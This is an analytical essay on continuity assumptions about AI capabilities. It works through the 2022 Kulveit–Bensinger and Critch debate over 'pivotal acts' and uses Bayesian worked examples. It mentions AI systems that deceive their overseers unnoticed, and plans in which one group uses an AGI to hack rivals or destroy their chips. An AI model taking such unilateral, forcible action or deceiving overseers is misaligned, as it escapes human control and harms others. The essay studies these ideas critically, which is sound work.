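# Continuity assumptions about intelligent systems: whether they are evidence of what will happen, and how they differ from claims about what is desirable

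## What a continuity assumption claims, and what evidence for it would be

A continuity assumption about intelligent systems is the assumption that systems with similar designs also have similar abilities and behaviour. These systems include animals, people, current computer programs and machines that nobody has built yet. A discontinuity assumption is the opposite assumption, that some systems have abilities that the systems closest to them in design lack altogether. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety argue about this because much of their planning depends on it. If ability grows gradually, people can study weak versions of a dangerous system before anyone builds a strong one, but if it grows in jumps, they may encounter the strong version first.

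Both assumptions concern what is possible and what is likely. Someone may dread the smooth progress they expect, or expect a sudden break but wish for a smooth path. In debate, people often shift between claims about what will happen and claims about what is desirable. This shift is easier to notice once it is clear what the factual claim says and what would count as evidence for it.

### Jumps and steep changes

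*Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022), a short post for AI safety researchers, starts from two graphs of a cliff. One shows the Heaviside step function, which goes from 0 to 1 at a single point without taking any value in between. The other shows a curve that is very steep. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 while x increases by less than a hundredth. From a distance this curve looks the same as the step, but under magnification it has a slope and passes through every value between 0 and 1. Below, "jump" means a cliff of the first kind and "steep change" means one of the second.

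Kulveit claims that people who expect jumps tend to sort AI systems into two categories, which he lists in a table, paraphrased here. In the table, "alignment" means getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend.

| Before the cliff | After the cliff |
|---|---|
| Systems without general reasoning, which fail far from their training data | General systems, whose abilities carry over to distant subjects |
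| Weak systems, which will not kill anyone and cannot help with alignment either | Strong systems, which could help with alignment but kill by default if they are misaligned |
| Systems that may have the wrong aims but have no skill at hiding them | Systems that model their overseers well enough to deceive them unnoticed |
| Weak acts | Pivotal acts: single deliberate acts that make a very large and lasting difference to whether humanity survives advanced AI |

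Someone who thinks in these boxes expects most trends and safety techniques that hold on the left to fail on the right. But each row is a claim about a different quantity, and Kulveit grants that a person could consistently expect a jump in generality but not in the speed of progress. He thinks few people do, because once they assume a jump in one quantity, they carry it over to the others and end up reasoning about two categories of system instead of several variables. Kulveit and Rob Bensinger argued over the last row that same year.

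### Smooth in what, and measured against what

A continuity assumption needs a quantity that varies between systems and a measure of how far apart two systems are. In *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation*, Franklin (2013) collects arguments that rely on continuity from ethics, biology and astronomy, and suggests that readers ask of each one exactly what space the variation takes place in.

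For computer programs, the choice of distance measure matters a great deal. If distance is the number of characters that differ, two neighbouring programs can behave quite differently, since deleting one character may stop a program from running at all. The continuity assumption becomes trivially true if distance is instead the difference in behaviour, because neighbours then behave alike by definition. A useful measure has to avoid both problems. One example is the amount of computation used in training. There is no agreed measure for minds in general. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places cells, slime moulds, organoids and engineered tissues on a map with three axes of complexity, but states that the map has no metric, so it shows the systems' relative positions but the distances between them have no numerical meaning.

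The choice of axis can also make the same history look smooth or abrupt. Kulveit's example is AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaZero looks like a jump beyond AlphaGo when progress is plotted against calendar time, but he writes that the jump is much less pronounced when the axis is something like the learning effort spent. A commenter under the post describes the reverse case, in which an AI system's power is plotted against the computing hardware it runs on. If the system becomes able to improve itself, its power increases while the hardware stays the same, so the graph shows a vertical line even though the change was gradual over time.

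This lets both sides avoid being proved wrong. Another commenter points out that the best-known sceptics of smooth progress, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, fully expect that someone will be able to draw a smooth curve through the arrival of advanced AI afterwards. They doubt that anyone can pick the right curve beforehand, or that it will be the curve that matters most in practice. Kulveit replies that he expects jumps in many quantities that nobody cares about, and that the disagreement is over the ones that matter. That seems right, so a continuity assumption has little content unless someone names the quantity and the axis in advance.

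Which systems count as neighbours also matters. A system can move through the space by training further, growing larger or changing its basic architecture. A remark in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* sets aside jumps within a single system's training, on the ground that they matter only if the finished system ends up far better than its predecessor. Kulveit does not expect the three kinds of movement to differ much. Someone who thinks a new architecture can start on a much steeper curve can accept nearly everything he says about training and still disagree with him on this point.

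A process can be smooth in one respect but not in another. A ball set down near the top of a ridge rolls without any break in its motion, yet two starting points very close together can send it into different valleys. One of Kulveit's commenters makes the same point about machine learning, where a process may be continuous from moment to moment while its final outcome depends discontinuously on some initial setting.

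### A bound on each step

Real systems do not form a curve, because a developer builds one and then another, with nothing between them. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a program and every program as a string of binary digits, so even the set of all possible minds is countable, meaning that its members could in principle be put in a numbered list. If the distance between two strings is the number of digits one must change, add or delete to turn one into the other, any two different strings are at least one digit apart. Every function on such a set of isolated points is continuous in the textbook sense, so assuming continuity alone rules nothing out.

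What can rule something out is a limit on how much may change per step. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the systems in the order in which people build them, q(s) the quantity of interest, and d the distance between two systems. The usable claim is then

|q(sₖ₊₁) − q(sₖ)| ≤ L × d(sₖ, sₖ₊₁)

where L is the most that q can change per unit of distance. (Mathematicians know this as a Lipschitz condition.) Suppose that q is a score from 0 to 100 on a test of skill at deception, that d counts doublings of the computation used in training, and that L is 5. A system with four times the computation of the last one can then score at most 10 points more.

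Any finite record of distinct systems satisfies the formula if L is set to the largest ratio in the record, so the formula's content depends entirely on the value of L. If L is 60, a single doubling can turn a hopeless deceiver into an expert one. The formula still holds, but anyone who tests the system after each doubling sees what looks like a jump. Kulveit's sharp line between a jump and a steep change therefore becomes a matter of degree for systems that people actually build, and what matters is how steep the change is compared with how often anyone tests for it.

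### The argument for in-between systems

The main consequence Kulveit draws from continuity is that other systems exist between those in his left-hand column and those in his right-hand column. He describes systems that are moderately strong, systems that reason generally but within strict limits, and systems that have begun to deceive but are bad at it. The mathematics behind this is the intermediate value theorem. If a quantity varies continuously along an unbroken line of systems, and is low at one end and high at the other, it takes every value in between.

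The theorem shows that such systems are possible, but not that anyone will build one, because developers move in discrete steps that can skip the middle. The bound from the previous section limits how much they can skip. If no step is longer than D, no step changes q by more than L × D, so for any level between the start and the end of the path, developers will have built a system within half of L × D of that level. With L at 5 and steps of one doubling, there will be a system within 2.5 points of any level of deceptiveness in that range. With steps of ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, the guarantee weakens to 25 points, a quarter of the whole scale. L is a property of the space of systems, but D depends on budgets, competition and how patient a company is, so no assumption about the space determines it.

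An in-between system may also exist too briefly to be useful. One commenter imagines a new learning algorithm that takes a program from random settings to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours, and to far beyond human ability in the next 24. The commenter does not call this realistic, but it satisfies Kulveit's definition and seems to bring none of the benefits he lists. Kulveit answers that developers with sensible monitoring could still stop partway, which may be true but requires a further assumption about developers.

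The theorem also applies to only one quantity at a time, while the systems Kulveit hopes for must be somewhat superhuman in a useful field, fairly general, and still bad at planning to kill everyone. Even if useful ability and lethal ability both rise smoothly, lethal ability can cross its threshold first.

### Two earlier pictures of the space

The idea of a space of minds is older than this debate. Aaron Sloman, the computer scientist who first mapped it, argued in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" against looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejected a gradual scale, writing that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Ball 2022, *The Book of Minds*). Sloman thought that the space contains many divisions, and he wanted researchers to survey what different minds can and cannot do and then explain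 the differences by the mechanisms inside them.

Sloman's position allows for smooth stretches between the breaks, so a continuity assumption should say which stretch it covers. The strength of his case is hard to judge, because he reasoned from the variety of computing mechanisms known at the time, and by Ball's account the mapping he called for had scarcely begun almost forty years later. Solé and colleagues think that part of the dispute over whether cognition forms a continuum or distinct kinds reflects a choice of method. The transitions look smooth if cognition is defined by minimal functions, such as sensing and responding, but nature falls into classes if the definition requires a nervous system or the use of symbols. Their own maps show clusters with large empty regions between them. They read the gaps in their map of systems without neurons as forms that neither evolution nor engineers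 have yet produced, rather than forms that cannot exist. In their map of human-machine pairings, a region that had long been mostly empty filled up when large language models arrived.

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contains the picture of possible minds best known in AI safety. It shows all of humanity as a tiny dot inside an ellipse of minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people. A wider volume around the ellipse holds whatever those minds might grow into, and a sphere around that volume holds all possible minds, most of them very strange. Yudkowsky's point about generalising is that, among minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, a statement about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a statement that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true.

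The large number of possible programs is a reason to be cautious about universal statements, though it doesn't disprove them, since some are theorems that hold however many programs there are. "Neighbouring systems always differ only a little" is a universal statement, so a single counterexample would refute it. "Some system of middling deceptiveness is possible" is an existential statement, and in so large a space it is probably true even if the space is full of jumps. The possibility of in-between systems is therefore weak support for continuity. Whether those systems lie on the path developers take is a harder question.

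### What would count as evidence

The standard way to say how far an observation should move someone uses three terms. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. The rule that joins them is simplest in odds:

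new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The deception test can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. The smooth hypothesis is that the score never rises by more than 5 points per doubling over the next ten doublings. The jump hypothesis is that it leaps once, with equal probability at each of the ten. An observer gives the smooth hypothesis 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and watches three doublings. If the smooth hypothesis is true, she will see no leap 98 per cent of the time; the other 2 per cent allows for measurement error. If the jump hypothesis is true, she will see no leap about 70 per cent of the time, because seven of the ten doublings are still to come. Three doublings without a leap therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 2.1, and her confidence from 60 to 68 per cent. If she had seen a leap, the ratio would have been 0.02/0.30,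 or one fifteenth, and her confidence would have dropped to about 9 per cent.

Quiet stretches count for little here and a single leap counts for a lot. The size of the effect also depends on the rival. Suppose that the jump hypothesis had placed the leap after the third doubling from the start, say because it ties the leap to a kind of reasoning that no system yet has. Then both hypotheses make three quiet doublings equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer has learned nothing about which is right. A good deal of the argument over AI has this form: one side points to a smooth record, and the other side never expected the record to be anything else so far. (Someone who first spread the leap over all ten doublings and moves it further out after each quiet one is doing something different, and should lose confidence along the way.)

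Inferring the properties of a system beyond all known ones is extrapolation, rather than interpolation between known ones, and Franklin's examples show that it becomes less secure with distance. Fifty years of records support a forecast of the worst flood in a hundred years much better than a forecast of the worst in a thousand. Astronomers trust their methods for measuring very distant objects because those methods agree with others on nearer ones, and they trust them more where the overlap is wide. Franklin concludes that greater closeness makes the argument stronger, but how much stronger, and why, remains unclear. For AI systems well beyond any that exist, there is no such overlap to check.

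Kulveit suspects that intuitions about continuity come more from how people do mathematics than from particular facts, and he does not claim to have settled the matter by observation. He compares these intuitions to a neural network trained on a lifetime of scientific reasoning, which single data points barely shift. Such an intuition may be worth something, because a prior can sum up a great deal of evidence that a person gathered long ago and can no longer list. But stating the prior adds nothing to that evidence. A listener who respects the speaker may move towards the stated probability because she guesses that good observations support it. Those observations are the evidence, and she can ask to hear them, but she can count them only once. If a researcher is 80 per cent confident of continuity because past technologies mostly improved by small steps, he cannot then cite those same small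 steps as a reason to go to 90.

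## The 2022 dispute between Jan Kulveit and Rob Bensinger over pivotal acts

In June 2022 Jan Kulveit, who wrote *Continuity Assumptions*, argued with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) over whether humanity needs a pivotal act to survive advanced AI. Kulveit traced their disagreement to different priors about smooth and sharp change. Bensinger replied that his views came from thinking about AI in particular, and that how often smooth change occurs has no bearing on what humanity needs to do. Most of the exchange took place in the comments under a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and the rest in a separate thread about the term "pivotal act".

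### Acts by one actor, processes by many

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues against a plan he had heard from dozens of people. Under this plan, the first group to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work) would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking rivals' computers or releasing tiny robots that destroy their chips. Its supporters reason that AGI could kill everyone, and that if rivals carry on, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. He writes that a company close to AGI could show outsiders what its systems can do, and that people who had doubted the danger could then help regulate AGI. He also thinks the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out, because rivals who hear of it become afraid and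 work faster, and the company has to hire people who are willing to sabotage others and may not trust one another.

His next post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), separates a large change from the way it comes about. Critch imagines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can disable, by electromagnetic pulse, any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He considers the process safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it alarms fewer people, but he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

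Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. His own usual example of a pivotal act, burning all GPUs (the chips used to train AI), was deliberately blunt, to make it obvious how frightening such acts are.

Critch's distinction depends on the number of actors, whereas continuity concerns how abrupt a change is. Fifty governments could agree on a ban and enforce it within a week, and one company could spend fifteen years quietly buying up the world's chip factories. Critch's worries about fear and recruitment count mainly against the company's plan, while an expectation of smooth change counts mainly against the ban. Kulveit and Bensinger mostly argued about "sharp acts" as though acting alone and acting suddenly always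 went together.

### The exchange

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. He favoured an act less destructive than burning chips, in which an AGI would build fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then watch the world's AGI projects and step in before anything dangerous happened. He feared that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many actors and stages, and that such plans would slow down the most careful developers. He also argued that a policy can be "safer" in the sense that it makes a group less likely to cause a disaster, without making a disaster less likely overall. His example was the American drug regulator, which restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm.

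Kulveit answered that talk of pivotal acts narrows people's attention to a few powerful, discrete actions. By his reading, the definition excludes a process with an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. He attributed the disagreement to two differences. The first was in continuity assumptions, since he thought Bensinger had a low prior on many acts smoothly changing humanity's course and a high prior on sharp turns. The second was in how likely each of them thought disaster was by default, because someone who expects disaster anyway has more reason to gamble.

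Bensinger rejected the first part. "Continuity assumptions are about what's likely to happen, not about what's desirable," he wrote. He claimed that good outcomes probably require a pivotal act, which could be true even if such acts are very unlikely. If the choice is between performing one and dying, the base rate of smooth events is irrelevant. He also rejected the talk of gambling and compared a pivotal act to the one key that fits a particular lock.

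Kulveit replied that continuity assumptions are about how the space looks, not about what is likely or desirable, and that forecasts often depend on how it looks. He added that Bensinger relied on sharp turns twice, expecting one to cause the disaster and another to be the only way out.

Bensinger gave a rough probability of 2 to 5 per cent that a pivotal process will be what saves the future, if anything does, and Kulveit gave the same range for the solution being an act that people plan as pivotal. If acts and processes are the only two routes, and both figures assume that humanity survives, then Bensinger's odds in favour of acts are between 19 to 1 and 49 to 1, and Kulveit's odds against them are in the same range. On those assumptions, moving either man to the other's position would take evidence with a likelihood ratio between about 360 and 2,400.

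In the thread about the term "pivotal act", Kulveit proposed that people stop using it because, he argued, it puts an artificial break in the space of actions and leads people to look for heroic deeds. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger considered the lack of precedents weak evidence, because AGI has its own causes and effects and need not resemble earlier events that worked differently. He thought that anyone who classifies the arrival of AGI as one of many "complex events" and reasons from how those usually go is ignoring nearly everything they know about it.

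Kulveit took the nuclear power plant as his model. Heroic firefighters may save a plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from layers of defence that stop failures from spreading. Small measures can add up. In an invented example, forty independent measures each remove 5 per cent of the remaining risk, which leaves only 13 per cent of the original risk (0.95⁴⁰), though none of the forty is pivotal. Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act requires a large positive difference a billion years later. He calls a step that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent highly desirable but not pivotal. Small steps can add up even if none meets this definition, but they might fail to if they all depend on the same thing. If all forty measures rely on people noticing when an AI system deceives them, a system that deceives them unnoticed gets past every one.

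### Four claims and the steps between them

Kulveit and Bensinger were discussing four questions: what the space looks like, what will probably happen, what a good outcome requires, and what is desirable. The table shows how far an answer to one supports an answer to another.

| Pair | What follows without help | What someone must add to get further |
|---|---|---|
| Space and forecast | If the space contains no smooth route, nobody will take one | If it does contain one, an account of which steps developers will choose |
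| Space and requirement | If no smooth route leads to safety, every safe future contains a sharp change | That the change must be deliberate, and the work of one actor |
| Space and desirability | Nothing | A ranking of the outcomes that the space allows |
| Forecast and requirement | If survival requires a sharp act and nobody will perform one, humanity will not survive | To infer from "sharp acts are rare" that humanity can do without one: good reason to think that enough futures go well without it |
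| Forecast and desirability | Nothing | A reason to value what usually happens |
| Requirement and desirability | Anyone who wants the outcome has some reason to want the act | That attempting the act makes the outcome likelier, at an acceptable cost |

Bensinger's objection is sound for the two pairs that combine a forecast with a claim about what is required or desirable. Most people never need a heart transplant, but that is no reason for a patient with a failing heart to decline one. The inference depends on the premise that enough futures go well without a sharp act, which is the point in dispute.

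Kulveit's reply is also sound, but it answers a different question. The claim that survival requires a sharp act is partly a claim about the space of possible trajectories, because it implies that smooth routes to safety are missing or out of reach. In the thread about the term, Kulveit asked Bensinger whether he meant that no trajectory exists on which humanity turns gradually from danger to safety, or that such trajectories exist but humanity won't follow one without significant deliberate effort. Kulveit found the first claim highly implausible and the second plausible. The second is much weaker, since the effort could consist of a thousand modest efforts by different people. Bensinger's slogan about acting or dying requires something close to the first claim, or a separate argument that the modest efforts would come too late.

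Kulveit also moves too quickly from the space of intelligent systems to the space of actions open to people and governments. AI ability could rise smoothly until an accident provokes a worldwide ban within a month, or it could leap overnight in a world whose institutions had spent twenty years preparing for it. Someone who assumes continuity among systems therefore needs a theory of politics before concluding anything about pivotal acts.

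### When most good futures contain a rare act

Invented numbers make Bensinger's point about base rates precise. Suppose that 10 per cent of possible futures contain a sharp act and that 30 per cent of those go well, while only 1 per cent of the other futures do. The share of good futures that contain a sharp act is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.039 = 77 per cent

Someone who believed these numbers could consistently say that a sharp act probably won't happen and that most of humanity's chance of a good future comes from one. Only 3.9 per cent of all futures would be good. The result depends on all three inputs, as a few variations show.

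| Futures with a sharp act | Chance of going well with one | Chance of going well without one | Share of good futures that contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 23% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| any share above zero | any chance above zero | 0% | 100% |

The last row is Bensinger's case, where the choice is to act or die. It is the only row where the base rate has no effect. In the second row, acts are ten times rarer than in the first, and most good futures happen without one. But a future with an act is still thirty times as likely to go well as a future without one, and that comparison is closer to what matters for someone deciding whether to act.

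But both the 30 per cent and the 1 per cent depend on views about the space of intelligent systems, because there are no past cases to count. The 1 per cent is that low if AI systems go straight from harmless to unstoppable. It might be 10 per cent, as in the third row, if there are in-between systems on which researchers can practise and if safety measures add up. Choosing 30 per cent means assuming that someone can build a system strong enough to perform the act and still safe enough to use. If those two properties rarely occur together, the figure might be 5 per cent, as in the fourth row. So Bensinger can set aside the base rate of smooth events, but his other two inputs still depend on assumptions about continuity.

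The figures also describe a correlation across futures, not the effect of choosing the act. Suppose that in 78 of 1,000 futures, developers have learned how to give an AI system the aims they intend. Half of those 78 go well whether or not anyone performs a sharp act, and none of the other 922 do. Developers who have learned this are also much more likely to attempt an act, so 60 of the 78 futures contain one, compared with 40 of the 922. Then 100 futures contain an act and 30 of them go well, while 900 do not and 9 of them go well. These proportions match the first example, and 77 per cent of good futures again contain an act. Yet the act makes no difference in any future, so a developer in one of the 922 who acts because of the correlation gains nothing.

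To decide whether a group should aim for a pivotal act, people would have to compare the likely results with those of aiming for something else. Much of the argument under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* was about this comparison. Critch maintained that it should include the harm done by the intention itself, because an act takes preparation, which frighten other laboratories for years. One commenter agreed that the intention causes problems, but pointed out that Critch had only listed them, without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. The commenter wrote that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though that danger is much easier to see. The commenter judged that aiming for an act by one group makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after accounting for rivals' reactions.

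They are arguing about the right quantity, but neither measures it. "Several orders of magnitude" is a guess, and it may rest on confusing completing an act with surviving because of it. Another participant doubted that a single act was feasible at all, arguing that a group that destroyed the world's chips would make an enemy of every government, and those governments would rebuild the factories unless the group could defeat their armies and then more or less govern the world. The commenter agreed that destroying the chips would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones.

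A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised a different objection to Critch. A group with an aligned AGI could ask it what to do, and a good adviser would talk the group out of a foolish act or into a wise one, so the group's earlier intentions hardly matter. This may be true of the final decision, but by then fear will already have made rivals hurry. The objection also assumes that the group has solved alignment, which Critch fears the race would prevent.

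### Bensinger's case for a break

Bensinger said the main argument for a fast takeoff was that AGI would be a powerful invention of a different kind from the AI of the time. He did not defend sharp change as a general rule about the world. In his view, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was not a "baby AGI", and AGI would contain new kinds of thinking that nobody could get by enlarging GPT-3. He wrote that nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot, or AlphaGo with a program that proves theorems. People who agree that small changes to one kind of machine bring small improvements can still disagree about whether two machines are of the same kind.

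The argument then depends on what makes two systems the same kind of thing. Washing machines and chariots are obviously different kinds, because anyone can look at how they work. AGI does not exist yet, so we can't compare it with current systems in the same way. If "different kind" means that the new system can do what the old one can't, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means that the new system uses a different mechanism, people can check the claim as new systems arrive by looking at whether developers used new mechanisms or enlarged old ones.

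Kulveit suspected that Bensinger believed in some hidden "core of generality". Bensinger accepted the gist but thought the phrase made an ordinary idea sound mystical. He wrote that if a machine can multiply both two-digit and four-digit numbers, it can probably multiply three-digit numbers too, because one method covers all of them. He also thought it would be harder to teach someone to find their way everywhere except in parking garages than to teach them to find their way in general. Similarly, he thought it would be odd if an excellent physicist could never learn any chemistry, since both sciences involve forming hypotheses, planning experiments and noticing anomalies. He added that humans can do all the sciences even though they evolved no special brain machinery for any of them.

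The multiplication example itself relies on continuity. Three lies between two and four, and Bensinger infers that the machine will handle it because similar methods work on similar tasks. This continuity across tasks leads him to expect a break between systems, since whether a system has the method determines whether it succeeds or fails at the whole family of tasks. Kulveit's post doesn't discuss this possibility.

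Shared structure supports the claim that abilities arrive together, but it doesn't show whether they arrive suddenly. A child learning long multiplication gets better at three-digit and four-digit problems at about the same time, but may take a year to do it, making fewer mistakes each month. To argue for suddenness, Bensinger added that AGI is an invention and that inventions happen at particular times, when a system goes from not working to working. He thought that Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, believed in such breaks as much as he did, and that they might disagree only about whether people had already made the invention and now just had to improve it. But the first working version of an invention may work very badly, and finding out how often first versions were already powerful requires looking at the history of technology.

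Bensinger advised studying each phenomenon by itself, because some things are continuous and others aren't, and a universal base rate can't distinguish them. (The philosopher of science John Norton similarly holds that facts about the subject, rather than a general rule, justify each inductive inference.) This advice is good where there are facts to study. Kulveit replied that nothing like AGI exists yet, so people who believe they are analysing it are choosing between analogies, largely by trained taste. The same difficulty applies to Kulveit, because anyone who consults a base rate must first decide whether AGI belongs with complex events, new inventions or the evolution of humans, and that choice can also be a matter of taste.

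### The charge of a hidden prior

Kulveit tried to state Bensinger's position in terms Bensinger would accept, then suggested how Bensinger had come to hold it. In Kulveit's account, people start with a deep prior about continuity in the space of intelligent systems. The prior guides their search through possible arguments, so most of the arguments they find support it. He added that this does not make the arguments wrong.

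Kulveit's evidence was a pattern in the views of Bensinger and others close to MIRI. They expected a break between one architecture and the next and, he believed, jumps in the ability of individual systems. They also placed most of their hope in futures with an equally sharp turn for the better. Kulveit judged that these views occurred together more often than one would expect, which suggested some hidden variable behind them.

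Bensinger argued instead that one view leads to the next. If AGI arrives suddenly and is very dangerous, people will have to act fast or die, and given that some fast act would work, they need a pivotal act. On this account, a second prior adds nothing to the explanation. He also denied having a prior in favour of breaks. He did not assume that everything is continuous, but he argued that this no more gave him a prior against continuity than not assuming that everything is spherical gave him a prior against spheres.

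One view only partly leads to the next. Bensinger needs the premises that a fast act would work, which he states, and that a response by many actors would be too slow, which Critch disputes. And a break between architectures does not imply jumps within the training of a single system. If people who believe in such breaks nearly always believe in such jumps, his explanation does not account for that. However, Kulveit only thought that Bensinger held both views, and he had no count of how many others did.

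A hypothetical survey shows why a correlation cannot settle the matter. Suppose someone asks 100 researchers whether AI ability will jump and whether humanity needs a pivotal act. Forty-one answer yes to both questions, 41 answer no to both, 9 expect only the jump and 9 believe only in the need for an act. The two views are clearly correlated, because half the researchers answer yes to each question and unrelated answers would have put about 25 people in each group.

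Kulveit's explanation fits these answers. Suppose half the researchers have a taste for sharp change and answer yes to each question with a probability of 90 per cent, while the rest do so with a probability of 10 per cent. If nothing else connects the answers, the expected number who say yes twice is 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41. Bensinger's explanation fits just as well. Suppose instead that nobody has such a taste. Fifty researchers expect a jump for reasons specific to AI, 41 of them infer that humanity needs a pivotal act, and 9 of the other 50 believe it needs one for other reasons. Both explanations predict the same four numbers, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a larger survey with the same two questions would not help decide between them.

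A third question could help if it asked about sharp change in a field where beliefs about AI imply nothing, such as whether new scientific theories replace old ones suddenly or gradually. Suppose half the researchers answer "suddenly". If a general taste influences their answers as strongly as before, about 41 of the 50 who expect a jump in AI should give that answer. If Bensinger is right, about 25 should. Kulveit suspects that these intuitions come from the way people do mathematics, so it could also help to ask about mathematical habits.

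Another test would be to watch people change their minds. Suppose 20 researchers expect a jump, about 16 of them also believe a pivotal act is needed, and new evidence then convinces all 20 that no jump is coming. If they had inferred the need for a pivotal act from the jump, the number who still believe in it should fall to about 4. If a separate taste supports both beliefs, the number should stay near 16, at least until the evidence weakens the taste too. Neither man had data for either test. Kulveit also did not say how much correlation one should have expected, so "more than expected" was an impression, though he knew many of the people involved.

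The two explanations can also both be true. A taste for sharp change may make someone more receptive to the premise that AGI is a new kind of invention, and they may then reach the other conclusions by argument. In that case, Kulveit is right about how Bensinger came to accept the premise, and Bensinger is right about how he reasoned from it.

### Debunking arguments and biased search

A debunking argument starts from what caused a belief and concludes that the believer should be less confident in it. Since every belief has a cause, the argument must also show that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. A man who believes it is raining because he took a pill that makes people believe it should check the window, but if he believes it because he saw the rain, knowing the cause should reassure him.

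The cause Kulveit proposes is a prior that he attributes to mathematical habits. To decide whether this prior is more like the pill or more like seeing the rain, we would need to know whether people with those habits make better forecasts about AI, and Kulveit's argument contains nothing on that.

The closest philosophical parallel is Hrishikesh Joshi's argument about party politics in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020). Joshi observes that Americans' political beliefs cluster into two camps, though many of the issues seem rationally unrelated. Someone who justifiably follows her party on all of them must think that her side is reliable on the disputed issues. This implies that the other side is anti-reliable, meaning that it gets many unrelated questions wrong, and it is hard to see why it would.

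Joshi's challenge depends on the issues being unconnected, as gun law and tax rates largely are. But a sudden and dangerous takeoff clearly has some bearing on whether people will have to act fast, so Bensinger can admit that his views go together and still deny that this is suspicious. The challenge is strongest for loosely connected issues, such as jumps within the training of one system. It also applies to the other camp. People who expect a smooth takeoff tend to expect in-between systems, trust in many small safety measures and prefer processes to acts, and *Continuity Assumptions* describes views on the different quantities as strongly correlated in practice. If a hidden prior explains these correlations, both camps have a reason to be less sure, but this is not an argument for continuity.

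Kulveit's other claim, that a prior steers the search for arguments, matches a finding in psychology. In experiments on belief polarisation, people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies, and afterwards they disagree more. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), asks how this happens and whether it is unreasonable. People give more attention to the studies that contradict their view than to those that support it, and many of the flaws they find in the opposing studies are real.

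Kelly illustrates this with two versions of a story in which Socrates gives Cebes, who is sure that humans have no immortal souls, an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes dogmatically concludes that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false. In the other, his doubt makes him examine the argument so closely that he discovers an equivocation in it. His prior belief explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in souls had found it. By the same standard, if Bensinger's point about shared structure is correct, it does not matter that a taste for sharp change may have led him to it. Kulveit concedes this when he says that the arguments may be right.

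The search can still distort the overall picture. Kelly notes that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person has thought of. Suppose one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence accepts it as the explanation and stops there, while a doubter looks for another explanation and may well find one. The same can happen in the argument over AI, although what each side finds may be real. A researcher who expects smoothness and sees AlphaZero leap past AlphaGo looks for an axis on which the leap is smaller, while one who expects jumps and sees a smooth graph looks for a more important quantity that the graph leaves out.

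So the balance of arguments a researcher knows is weaker evidence than each argument taken by itself. Suppose there are ten good arguments for jumps and ten for smoothness, and a researcher has found eight for jumps and two for smoothness. All ten are as good as she thinks they are, but the eight-to-two split reflects where she searched. If she knows this, she should expect that there are more good arguments for smoothness than she has found.

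All of this could be true even if both men are rational. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that some evidence is easier to recognise when it points one way than the other. People can then drift far apart through a long series of updates, each of which they could expect to make their beliefs more accurate. In an earlier essay for Phenomenal World, he grants that he can show only that people could polarise rationally in this way, not that they do. If Dorst is right, predicting a researcher's conclusions from his background is not enough to show that he reasoned badly.

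A fair rule for compromising on how confident to be would not end this kind of dispute. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, argues that people have elegant ways to adjust their confidence when others disagree, but no comparable solution when others refuse to moderate how they gather evidence. Kulveit and Bensinger could each have lowered their confidence and kept looking for arguments in the same places. Kulveit expected the discussion to lead nowhere because their priors were so far apart. Bensinger was more hopeful because he thought Kulveit had misunderstood almost every part of his view, and that people can correct misunderstandings. When Kulveit then tried to state that view, Bensinger agreed that he expected a sharp break but complained that Kulveit was still treating generality as something occult. In the same comment, he gave the 2 to 5 per cent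 figure for pivotal processes.

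## Mendeleev's missing elements: a continuity assumption that could be tested

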